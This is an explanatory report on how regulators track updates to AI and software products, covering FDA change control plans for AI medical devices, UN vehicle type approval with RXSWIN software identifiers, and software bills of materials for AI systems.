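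Under the plan, a retrained model must have a sensitivity above 88% and a specificity above 83%. It isn't enough for the scores themselves to be above those limits, because a model can do well on a limited set of X-rays by luck. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to be above the limit too. For a score p on n X-rays, that lower end is approximately

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The manufacturer tests each new model on 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 2,000 without.

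| Model and measure | Correct | Score | Lower end | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, sensitivity | 920 of 1,000 | 92% | 90.3% | 88% | Pass |
| Model A, specificity | 1,740 of 2,000 | 87% | 85.5% | 83% | Pass |
| Model B, sensitivity | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.6% | 88% | Pass |
| Model B, specificity | 1,680 of 2,000 | 84% | 82.4% | 83% | Fail |

Model A passes both tests. If the manufacturer has followed the rest of the protocol, it can release the model without applying to the FDA, update the performance figures in the labelling and tell hospitals about the change.

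Model B finds more collapsed lungs than Model A, but it fails the specificity limit in the plan the FDA authorised. In a hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them with a collapsed lung, Model B would find about ten more cases than the original device but raise about 98 more false alarms. The manufacturer must record the failure and keep Model B out of use, even though some doctors might welcome that trade. The manufacturer could still submit Model B to the FDA as a separate change.

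The FDA allows a retest if the manufacturer finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. A fault in the test computer might qualify. Retesting in the hope of a better score would raise the chance that a model passes by luck. A model whose true specificity is exactly 83% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the specificity test. If the manufacturer tried 20 such models on independent sets of X-rays, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Reusing one test set also biases the results, because developers gradually learn what does well on it, so the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias if they use test data more than once.

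Fibresolve is a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised a change plan along with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same statistical endpoints for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also compared the updated version with the previous one in subgroups of patients, to check that a better average didn't hide worse results for some groups.

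### Changes that don't fit the plan

A plan can't take a device beyond its intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients a device is meant for) too hard to assess in advance. In FDA examples, the manufacturer of a skin-lesion reader could use its plan to add smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification. It would need a new submission to add a heat-sensing camera that the plan didn't mention, or to offer the software directly to patients when the FDA had authorised it for doctors.

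In another example, a manufacturer retrains a hospital monitor to detect the onset of a medical crisis more reliably, and unexpectedly finds that the new model can also predict a crisis before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which requires a new submission because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions. The example leaves open what should happen if a manufacturer notices a new ability but makes no claim about it.

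A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In an example about software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard, the method for determining the right answer. The FDA had not agreed to accept results based on that standard, so the manufacturer must apply again.

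If a change isn't in the plan, the ordinary rule applies, and the manufacturer may need only to document the change. If a change is in the plan but the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol, the change will probably need a new submission. Releasing it without one would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize the device or seek a court order. A manufacturer can, however, decide not to make a planned change.

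Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too. Otherwise, the manufacturer of the X-ray reader could respond to Model B's failure by lowering the specificity limit to 82%. The FDA recommends sending a marked-up copy showing every edit, and it reviews mainly the changes. Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA includes in its authorisation letter, so an inspector can check which limits applied when the manufacturer released an update.

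The law also stops planned changes from changing the baseline for other devices. A competitor that wants to use the X-ray reader as its predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. The improved version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. In that submission, the manufacturer summarises the changes it has made under the plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether each was adequate.

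### What users and public databases show

The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that a device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should add a description of the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. It might also provide a version history. The labelling should leave out planned changes that the manufacturer hasn't made, since a doctor might otherwise rely on a feature the device lacks.

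The FDA's public summary of the device should cover the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each change must achieve, and how users will hear about it. Manufacturers can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A hospital that reads the summary for the invented X-ray reader should therefore learn that the manufacturer may retrain the model, and perhaps also the 88% and 83% limits. It would have to check the current labelling to learn that Model A is now in use and scores 92% and 87%.

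Most medical devices in the United States also carry a unique device identifier (UDI), a code that hospitals can record and investigators can look up. When a change produces a new version or model, the manufacturer has to assign a new identifier and enter it in the FDA's public device database. But FDA rules define a version or model as devices whose specifications and performance stay within set limits. The company responsible for the label chooses those limits, and if they are wide, a device with a retrained AI model might keep its old identifier. The database also has no field for sensitivity or specificity, so a hospital that sees a new identifier can tell that the device changed but not how the change affected its accuracy.

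### How many manufacturers use plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Only 28 of them (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan. Radiology had the most (15), followed by neurology (four) and anaesthesiology (three). US companies made 17 of the 28 devices.

Totals for all years are less reliable. Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* put the number of devices with plans at around 107 by August 2025. Even if all of these were AI devices, they would make up less than 9% of the 1,247 that Li and colleagues counted, though many of those 1,247 are older than the law on plans. A commercial website, 510k Database's *PCCP*, lists 113 submissions through the end of 2025, with 37 in microbiology and 32 in radiology. It calls the microbiology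 products AI diagnostics, but the total may include devices without AI. The site also wrongly cites the law's cybersecurity section, which requires software bills of materials for some devices, as the basis for plans.

More recent evidence also suggests that most manufacturers do not use a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum in which Patryk Dabek and colleagues called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

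These counts sort plans by specialty or country, so they don't show how many plans allow retraining, how many only cover adding compatible equipment, or how much of each plan the public can read. Low use may not mean that plans work badly, because a company that rarely updates its model has little reason to write a plan. Manufacturers may also avoid plans because they have to design tests for changes they may never make, and because other countries may not accept the plan.

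### Other countries' rules

In the EU, manufacturers of most medium- and high-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against the rules. They generally need its approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The EU guidance document MDCG 2020-3 covers only devices that still rely on a certificate under the older directives, and explains which changes are significant enough that a device can no longer use that certificate. A new algorithm or diagnostic feature can be significant, but a minor bug fix or security patch usually isn't. This approach resembles the FDA's ordinary rule more than a PCCP, while the AI Act's exception for changes determined in advance is closer to a PCCP.

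Other regulators have taken up the idea of a change plan. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, agreed on five guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada, which are presented in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, published broader principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The forum recommends that plans have clear limits, be based on risk and evidence, be transparent to users and cover the device's whole life.

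The forum's version closely follows the American one. It has the same three parts, keeps changes within the original intended use, and blocks any change that misses its pass marks. It isn't binding, though, and some countries still don't accept plans. Countries may also differ on whether a manufacturer can make small edits to a plan without a new authorisation. A company that sells the same X-ray reader in several countries might therefore be able to release Model A in one country but have to wait for approval in another.

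### Why the method suits narrow products

The X-ray reader does one task, so the FDA can decide in advance which mistakes matter and how many are acceptable. This would be much harder for a chatbot that answers any medical question. A retrained version might give better advice on diabetes but worse advice on drug interactions, and could still meet a plan's single accuracy limit. The manufacturer could set a separate limit for each subject, but every added subject would require more tests, and patients would still ask about subjects the manufacturer had left out.

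In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risks, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. FDA (2026) acknowledged that these devices may pose risks that other software and AI devices don't. In October, US and UK officials discussed rules better suited to these products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

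Plans also depend on having correct answers to test the device against. For a collapsed lung, specialists might compare the X-ray with a more detailed scan. For some conditions, the best available standard is the opinion of several doctors, who can disagree or all be wrong. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, even a perfect classifier would score only about 95%, so a manufacturer couldn't use those answers to show that retraining had raised accuracy from 96% to 98%. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how uncertain their reference standard is.

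The manufacturer must also be able to predict its changes. It probably knows that hospitals will buy new scanners and that it will collect more X-rays, but it is less likely to know which new types of model will be available in three years or what they will be able to do. A very broad plan might cover more of these possibilities, but the FDA would have little basis for judging them. So plans are most useful for routine improvements, and the largest changes in ability will often need a new submission.

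### Public information and monitoring after release

Outsiders often know too little about the original device to judge whether an update has made it better or worse. In the study of 168 devices authorised in 2024, only 77 public summaries gave any information on the sex, race or ethnicity of the people in the data, and only 26 covered race or ethnicity. If retraining made a device less accurate for Black patients and its summary had not covered race or ethnicity, a reader would have no earlier figure to compare with the new one.

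Li and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 1,227 public summaries. About 10% described a prospective study, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the cases. The FDA requires such studies mainly for certain kinds of device. The share describing tests at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. Manufacturers describe their studies in very different detail, so some summaries may leave out tests that were done. A buyer who has only the summary can't tell whether a test was left out or never done.

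Change plans could keep users better informed if manufacturers follow the FDA's recommendations and update their labelling after each planned change. Under the ordinary rule, a minor change may be recorded only in the company's files. With a change plan, the FDA also sees the test methods before the change happens. But the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed, and nobody outside the company has to check the results before patients are affected.

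A device can also get worse when the manufacturer hasn't changed it. If a hospital buys new X-ray machines or starts to see older patients, the images may differ from those the model was trained on, which is known as data drift. A plan can make drift a reason to retrain, but only if the manufacturer monitors for it. The FDA expects manufacturers with a plan to monitor safety and performance as they make changes, and *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring plans to detect drift. For some devices, though, the manufacturer may have only the information that hospitals choose to send back.

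The FDA's database of reported injuries, deaths and malfunctions is an imperfect way to catch problems with devices. Li and colleagues used their language model to reclassify 1,841 reports about AI devices, and the resulting event type differed from the manufacturer's in 119 of them. Four human reviewers examined a sample of reports where the model's codes differed from the manufacturer's. They often had no preference between the two classifications of the event, but when they did, they chose the model's 88% of the time.

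Some reports understated the harm and others overstated it. One manufacturer had filed the death of a 78-year-old stroke patient during an MRI scan as an injury, but all four reviewers thought it should have been filed as a death. They also all agreed that three reports filed as deaths should have been filed as malfunctions. With mistakes like these, an analyst who only counts deaths before and after an update could miss a real problem or find a false one. A missed diagnosis may never reach the database, because it may not meet the definition of an adverse event or nobody may realise that the software was wrong. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track such errors and link adverse events to particular updates.

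Supporters of plans point out that delay can also harm patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated reviews could hold up useful improvements to surgical AI. If Model A finds two more collapsed lungs in every hundred, a six-month wait for clearance would leave some patients undiagnosed. This is a good argument for letting manufacturers release routine improvements quickly, but not for keeping their test results private, because a manufacturer could send those to the FDA on the day of release without delaying the update.

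## How does vehicle type approval link an approval to a software version?

Carmakers can't send every car to a laboratory, so under type approval an authority has a few representative vehicles tested and certifies that the type meets the rules. The manufacturer then declares that every car it builds matches that type. Cars used to change little after leaving the factory, but manufacturers now send software updates that change steering, braking and driver assistance in cars already on the road. Since 2021 a UN regulation has set rules for tracking which software each approval covers.

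### The approval file

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the type approval procedure for cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers. A manufacturer applies to one authority in one member state and submits an information folder with drawings, data and a description of the type. The authority designates testing laboratories, called technical services, to carry out the tests. The authority and the technical services can demand access to the vehicle's software and algorithms. The authority adds the test reports to the folder to form the information package.

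The package is the baseline for later changes. Its index lists every change to the approval in date order, and the authority must keep the package for ten years after the approval ends. The authority attaches the package to a numbered certificate and makes a copy, including the test reports or results, available to the other member states' authorities. If the authority refuses an approval, the manufacturer can't apply for the same type in another member state.

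After approval, the authority checks samples at the manufacturer's premises at least once every three years, unless a more specific rule sets another interval. These checks show whether new cars match the approval file. They reveal little about a four-year-old car that has had twenty updates, although separate market surveillance authorities can test vehicles already in use.

A car's overall approval usually rests on narrower approvals for systems such as brakes and steering. Many of these follow numbered UN Regulations, such as No. 79 for steering. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply a UN Regulation accept one another's approvals under it.

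### Revision, extension or new approval

The manufacturer must tell the authority without delay about any change to the details recorded in the package, even if it considers the detail minor. By contrast, a developer under the EU's code for AI models can decide that a change isn't material. After being notified, the vehicle authority chooses one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | Test | What the authority issues |
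|---|---|---|
| Revision | Recorded details have changed, but the type still complies and nobody needs to repeat an inspection or test | Revised pages showing the change and the date, or an updated package |
| Extension | Compliance needs further inspections or tests, or the text of the certificate has changed, or new legal requirements apply to the type | An updated certificate with the next extension number and the reason |
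| New approval | An extension can't cover the change | A new certificate, if a new application succeeds |

If a manufacturer changes the supplier of a plastic cover shown in one of the drawings, the authority can replace the page, which is a revision. If the manufacturer fits a heavier battery, the car may need new brake tests, which would make the change an extension. A trivial change, such as a new company address on the certificate, can also result in an extension, so a car with extension number 9 hasn't necessarily changed more than one with extension number 2.

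The EU regulation sets no numerical limit on how big a change an extension can cover. The limit depends largely on how a type is defined. An annex lists features that all vehicles of one type must share, so changing one of them would normally create a new type. The authority must also reject an application for a new type if the changes are too small to create one. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave a bad record behind by applying for a new approval.

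If a car's or van's package goes seven years without an update, or ten years for heavier vehicles and trailers, the authority must also verify that the type still complies with all the relevant rules, though it doesn't have to repeat the tests. Every update restarts this period, so a model that changes often might never undergo this periodic check.

These rules work well for anything the package describes. But if the package doesn't mention the steering software's version, a new version might not change any recorded detail, and the manufacturer would have nothing to report.

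### What the manufacturer must decide before an update

UN Regulation No. 156 addresses the link between approval and software version. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles whose software can be updated, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an online copy of the original version, counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so a manufacturer that alters one setting has to assess the change as it would new code.

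An authority first examines the manufacturer, which needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking, delivering and recording updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can recheck the manufacturer at any time and withdraw the certificate. The authority or a technical service also tests a vehicle of each type to see whether the manufacturer does what its documents describe. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

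For each update, the manufacturer must then answer several questions:

- Will the update affect any approved system, or change a parameter that defines the system or that formed part of its approval?
- Will it add, alter or enable functions that weren't present or enabled at approval? Here the manufacturer considers whether entries in the information package will need to change, whether the test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the change affects the approval.
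- Will it affect any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation, or change what the vehicle could do when its owner registered it?

The word "enable" covers features that are dormant when a car leaves the factory. If an owner later pays to switch on automatic lane changing, the manufacturer has to assess that change too, even if the code has been in the car from the start. As under the FDA's rule for medical devices, the manufacturer compares the updated product with its approved or registered state, not just with the previous version.

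The manufacturer first judges whether an update is relevant to the approval, and the authority may never hear about an update that the manufacturer considers irrelevant. But the manufacturer has to document every update, recording its purpose, the systems affected, which of them have approvals, whether the update affects the requirements for those approvals, and whether the manufacturer asked an authority to approve the change. An auditor can therefore find the updates that the manufacturer didn't submit and check its reasons.

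The manufacturer must also record the configuration of the approved systems before and after the update, list the target vehicles, and confirm that the update is compatible with each vehicle's last known configuration. The list shows which vehicles were meant to receive the update, so a car parked in an underground garage all winter could be on it and still have the old software in spring. The manufacturer must be able to tell owners whether an update succeeded, but the regulation doesn't expressly require it to send the authority a list of successful installations.

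### How an RXSWIN works

An RXSWIN, or RX Software Identification Number, identifies the software that matters for one approval. The X stands for the number of the UN Regulation, so the steering identifier is R79SWIN. A car may have several identifiers, one for each regulation.

The manufacturer assigns each identifier, which must be unique. An identifier covers all the software that contributes to the approved characteristics, even if it runs on different computers in the car. For example, an R79SWIN might cover programs in the steering motor and in the camera that finds lane markings.

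For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register that authorities can audit. The register lists the relevant software versions before and after every update, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files. This data is often a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, its hash will almost certainly be different.

The manufacturer must issue a new RXSWIN when a software change leads to an extension or a new approval. A revision doesn't require one. The identifier therefore follows the state of the approval and can stay the same through several software versions.

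Anyone with suitable equipment must be able to read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port, the socket that garages use to look up faults. The manufacturer must protect the RXSWIN against unauthorised changes. A manufacturer that doesn't store the RXSWIN on the car must declare the software versions to the authority, update the declaration whenever a version changes, and make the version numbers readable through the port.

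### One steering update and one minor fix

Suppose that a car has a lane-keeping function that steers through gentle bends. The information package gives its maximum sideways acceleration as 2.0 metres per second squared, and the car's R79SWIN is A07. The manufacturer wants to raise the maximum to 2.5, which is still within the limit for cars in the steering regulation. The highest speed at which the function can follow a bend is

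v = √(a × r)

where a is the maximum sideways acceleration and r is the radius of the bend. For a bend with a radius of 250 metres, the update raises this speed from about 80 to 90 kilometres an hour.

The manufacturer assesses the update and finds that it will change an entry in the package and that the old test results no longer cover the car, because the laboratory tested it at the lower maximum. The manufacturer notifies the authority. The authority has the technical service repeat the lane-keeping tests but not the tests of the mechanical steering, which the update doesn't affect. The car passes, and the authority issues an extension, numbered 4 because the type already has three.

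The manufacturer then replaces A07 with A08 and enters the new software versions and their hashes in its register. According to its records, 1,500 of the 40,000 cars it wants to update have an older steering motor that can't run the new software, so it prepares the update for only the other 38,500. Before installation, the manufacturer must be able to tell owners what the update is for, how it changes the car and how long it will take. If an installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. An inspector who later plugs into a car will read A08 if it has been updated and A07 if it is one of the 1,500.

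A month later, the manufacturer discovers that the steering computer fills up its error log too quickly. The fix changes how often the computer writes to the log and doesn't affect the steering, so the old tests still cover the car. The software goes from version 5.0 to 5.0.1. If the package gives the exact version number, the manufacturer must report the change and the authority can issue a revised page. If it doesn't, the manufacturer may only need to document the fix. In both cases the R79SWIN remains A08, so the register has to show that A08 covers both versions.

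A harder case would be an update that retrains the neural network that recognises lane markings. The maximum acceleration would stay at 2.5 and no entry in the package would change, but the car might steer differently on a wet road at night. The manufacturer would have to decide whether the old tests still cover the updated car, and Regulation No. 156 gives no numerical threshold for that decision.

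### The 2026 work on the rules

The original regulation applies its RXSWIN rules only to vehicle types that use an RXSWIN. In November 2025 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts these regulations, updated the RXSWIN rules in a new version, the 01 series of amendments. Forty-two parties voted for it and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows UN vehicle rule-making.

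The forum also adopted general wording on software identification for use in other regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025) reproduces a paragraph under which manufacturers must identify all the hardware and software that influenced performance in an approval test, and this information is attached to the test report. Later readers of the report would then know which version the laboratory tested. But the wording is in a resolution, so the forum still has to add it to each regulation.

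#### An identifier for each regulation

Much of the work in 2026 has been about linking approvals to software versions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to amend 13 regulations, including those on steering and emergency braking, by adding provisions on software identification and software updates. According to an interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles under the 01 series needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for that system. If the lane-keeping update also affected an approval for stability control, the car would need a second RXSWIN.

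The plan would also let manufacturers obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already registered. Suppose a manufacturer switches to a better camera in 2027. New cars might run version 6 of the software while older cars can only run version 5, and both may need updates for years. The manufacturer could keep extending the approval for the older cars after it stops making them.

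None of this was final by September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* lists further edits, including one that would also apply the RXSWIN provisions to earlier versions of several regulations. The responsible working party asked for a set of amendments to the plan to be resubmitted as an official document at its next session.

OICA, the international association of carmakers, doubts that every regulation needs its own RXSWIN provisions. In February it raised a concern that these could create circular references with Regulation No. 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). But leaving them out also causes uncertainty. GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* reports that Japan asked whether manufacturers can make updates that affect an approval at all under a regulation that doesn't refer to the new wording. Prohibiting such updates could block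 useful ones, but allowing them means some approved systems will change without an identifier to show it.

#### Declaring software versions

The document with the interpretation of the 01 series also proposes deleting the duty to update the declaration of software versions whenever a version changes, because manufacturers will already declare versions under each regulation. This would avoid duplicate paperwork, but the two declarations may not be equivalent. For cars that don't store an RXSWIN, manufacturers must update the existing declaration after every version change, including fixes like 5.0.1. If the new declaration is required only when a manufacturer seeks an approval or an extension, authorities would no longer hear about the smaller changes.

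#### Components and multistage vehicles

A supplier may sell the same braking unit to several carmakers and update its software for all of them. Some components can have their own approvals, and in May 2026 the UN's experts were still discussing whether the RXSWIN should apply to those components. They had set up a separate group to work on component approvals.

Multistage vehicles have more than one manufacturer, as when one company builds a van and another turns it into an ambulance. The van maker may later send a steering update that it tested on vans weighing a tonne less than the ambulance. EU law requires the second company to give the authority full details of its changes when it applies for its own approval, which is more than the AI Act requires of most companies that modify an AI system. But the van maker still needs to know the ambulance's configuration before it sends the update.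 Industry groups submitted proposals on software updates for multistage vehicles in November 2025 and March 2026. In September, the experts were also still reviewing multistage-vehicle amendments to the companion regulation on cybersecurity.

#### Whose certificate counts?

Countries accept one another's vehicle approvals under the UN rules but disagree about whether to do the same for certificates for update management systems. At a meeting in September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic recognition, while industry representatives described situations in which manufacturers might need it (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2025).

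In March 2026 Germany proposed that the authority that approves a vehicle should also have to issue the company's certificate. It had found a case in which one authority approved the vehicle and another issued the certificate, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. If authority A has certified the company and authority B has approved the car, B may be the first to notice that updates are going wrong, but only A can withdraw the certificate.

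The UK replied that the certificate covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so Germany's rule would have "huge consequences" for companies that use several approval authorities. It suggested letting authorities accept one another's certificates voluntarily and adding rules on how they exchange information. That would solve much of the problem with less burden, provided that the authority that issued the certificate passes on its audit findings and the authority that accepts it can ask the issuer to act. France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK submitted a joint proposal in May, and the expert group was still reviewing proposals on the subject in September.

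### Automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 and a companion technical regulation. They are expected to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A steering test on a marked track covers only a few of the situations that a self-driving car will meet, and the new rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than earlier vehicle rules did. They depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, on monitoring and reporting in service, and on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) includes an explanation by one of the experts who led the work.

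According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management for the system's full life cycle, and must continuously monitor and report how the vehicles perform. Authorities will therefore receive information after approval that a one-off test can't provide. The reports could also reveal problems that no update caused, such as a driving system that does badly when a city introduces a new kind of roadworks sign.

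The treatment of updates seems less settled. In May 2026, a month before the vote, the experts' list of further work still included "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer that retrains its driving software every month needs to know how much the software can change before an authority must review the safety case again. If every retraining triggers a review, the authority will have a new file to review each month. If only a change in the written safety case does, the manufacturer could replace most of the driving software without a review, as long as it considers the old argument still valid.

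### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the new technical regulation as including the same kind of monitoring after deployment. The regulation is meant to suit countries that don't use type approval, of which the United States is the largest market. Manufacturers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy and test them afterwards. An American manufacturer could raise the maximum for its lane-keeping function, check for itself that the car still met the standards, and send out the update on the same day.

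A manufacturer that establishes that its vehicles break a standard or have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. This is a recall even if the repair is a software update that owners receive at home. The recall report is public and describes the fault, the number of vehicles and the remedy.

This system allows quick improvements, but a risky function can reach the road before any official has considered it. In October 2020 Tesla began sending some customers driving software with a "rolling stop" feature, which let cars pass through certain junctions with stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars to remove the feature in early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA. Under Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer would have had to assess the new function before releasing it, although the manufacturer or an authority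 could still have misjudged it.

The American record also depends on someone classifying a problem as a defect. In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. NHTSA was already investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In October it wrote to Tesla to ask why there had been no recall, noting that a manufacturer must file one if an update fixes a safety defect. If an update changes how a car drives but doesn't fix a defect, the manufacturer doesn't have to file a recall, and its release notes may be the only public record of the change.

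A recall doesn't prove that the repair worked, either. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

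### Evidence from practice

American recalls leave a public record, but there is much less evidence about how well Regulation No. 156 works. No approval authority seems to publish its audits of update management systems, the number of certificates it has withdrawn, or the number of updates that manufacturers released without a required approval. Violations could still have occurred without becoming public, because authorities have to keep manufacturers' technical secrets confidential, and an update that a company wrongly classified as minor would be discovered only if someone audited the decision. Type approval has also missed deliberate deception before, most famously in the diesel emissions fraud.

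The best available evidence is about gaps in the rules. In a presentation, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed two unfinished tasks. The first was to add the RXSWIN to the regulations for individual systems, and the second was to harmonise national laws so that manufacturers could make updates relevant to approval on cars already registered. Five years later, the UN was still working on the first. Its plan for separate approvals would help with the second, but national law still largely governs registration.

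A software update can also make a national vehicle register out of date by changing details it records. EReg, an association of European registration authorities, calls these details "dynamic vehicle characteristics". For instance, if an owner buys a software upgrade that raises the engine's power from 150 to 180 kilowatts, the type approval may cover both figures while the register still shows 150.

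Authorities may also be unable to interpret an identifier they can read. The manufacturer keeps the register that links each RXSWIN to its software versions, and Japan has asked whether any authority other than the one that granted the approval should have access to that register. Until the UN settles this, an inspector in Tokyo who reads A08 from a car approved in Germany may be unable to find out which software the car should be running.

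## What can a software bill of materials tell a regulator about an AI system?

An RXSWIN identifies the software relevant to a vehicle's approval, but only the manufacturer's register shows which programs that software includes. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and where they came from. The maker can share this list with customers and regulators. Cybersecurity agencies have promoted SBOMs for years, and in May 2026 agencies from the G7 countries published guidance on extending them to AI.

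### Finding out who has a faulty component

Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and those components often contain others. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a vulnerable program by getting it to log a short piece of text. A fixed version came out quickly, but many organisations struggled to find out which of their products contained Log4j, because it was often inside another component.

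With an SBOM for each product, a hospital could have searched them all for Log4j. If 12 of its 300 programs contained an affected version, it could have worked on only those 12. This only works if the SBOMs are complete. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), aims for SBOMs complete enough that if one doesn't list a faulty component, the customer can conclude that the flaw doesn't affect the product.

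A match doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable, because a program can contain a faulty component without running the faulty part. Software makers can therefore publish separate security advisories that state which of their products are vulnerable.

### The 2026 minimum elements

CISA and 17 partner agencies from Europe, Asia, North America and Oceania published the minimum elements for a software bill of materials on 29 July 2026, replacing a 2021 version from another US agency. The minimum elements are guidance and create no new legal duties. They include 17 data fields, ten of them new since 2021.

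| What the fields describe | Fields |
|---|---|
| The SBOM itself | Author, author's signature\*, version\*, time of last change, format name\*, format version\*, name of the tool that generated it\*, version of that tool\*, generation context\* |
| Each component | Producer, name, version, identifiers, hash value\*, hash algorithm\*, licence\*, relationship to other components |

The generation context records whether the author made the list from the source code, while turning that code into a working program, or from the finished program. Lists made at different stages can differ, for example if the final step adds a component that isn't named in the source code. The hash lets a customer check that a file is the one on the list.

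There are also six practices, and the one about frequency matters most for keeping records current. Every new build or release should have a new SBOM, even if the only change is an updated component. The author should also issue a revised SBOM after finding an error or learning something new about a component, even if the software hasn't changed. Unlike a developer under the EU's code for AI models, the author doesn't first have to decide whether a change is material.

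Another practice is that when a field has no information, the SBOM's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The 2021 version didn't separate the two. The difference is useful to a regulator, who can demand withheld information from the author but may have to look elsewhere for information the author never had. Customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential details.

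The 2021 version asked only for top-level components, the ones a program uses directly. The new one asks for all components, including components of components, which is how many programs included Log4j. The 2021 version also asked customers to tolerate mistakes because the practice was new. Under the new one, authors should correct errors promptly, and customers may consider errors when judging a supplier's risk. The other two practices are to share SBOMs promptly with those who need them and to use a widely supported machine-readable format, currently either SPDX or CycloneDX.

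These rules were written for ordinary software and fit AI less well. An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, although it may include configuration files that matter for security. A system prompt is a text file, and a model's weights are arguably data. CISA accepts that AI systems may have components its fields don't capture, but it adds no fields for them and refers readers to the G7's guidance.

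### The G7's list for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* between August 2025 and February 2026. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, announced it on 13 May in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), which lists faster responses to vulnerabilities and security breaches as a main benefit. The guidance is voluntary. It adds 50 fields, which it calls elements, to those of an ordinary SBOM and groups them into seven clusters.

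| Cluster | Fields | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when, with which tool and in which format |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's name, version, date of last update, components, intended application area, inputs and outputs, and how data moves between its parts and to outside services |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, size, architecture, training methods, description and links to documents such as model cards |
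| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's name, content, hash, source, sensitivity, licence and statistical features |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures such as input and output filters, certificates, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime and response time |

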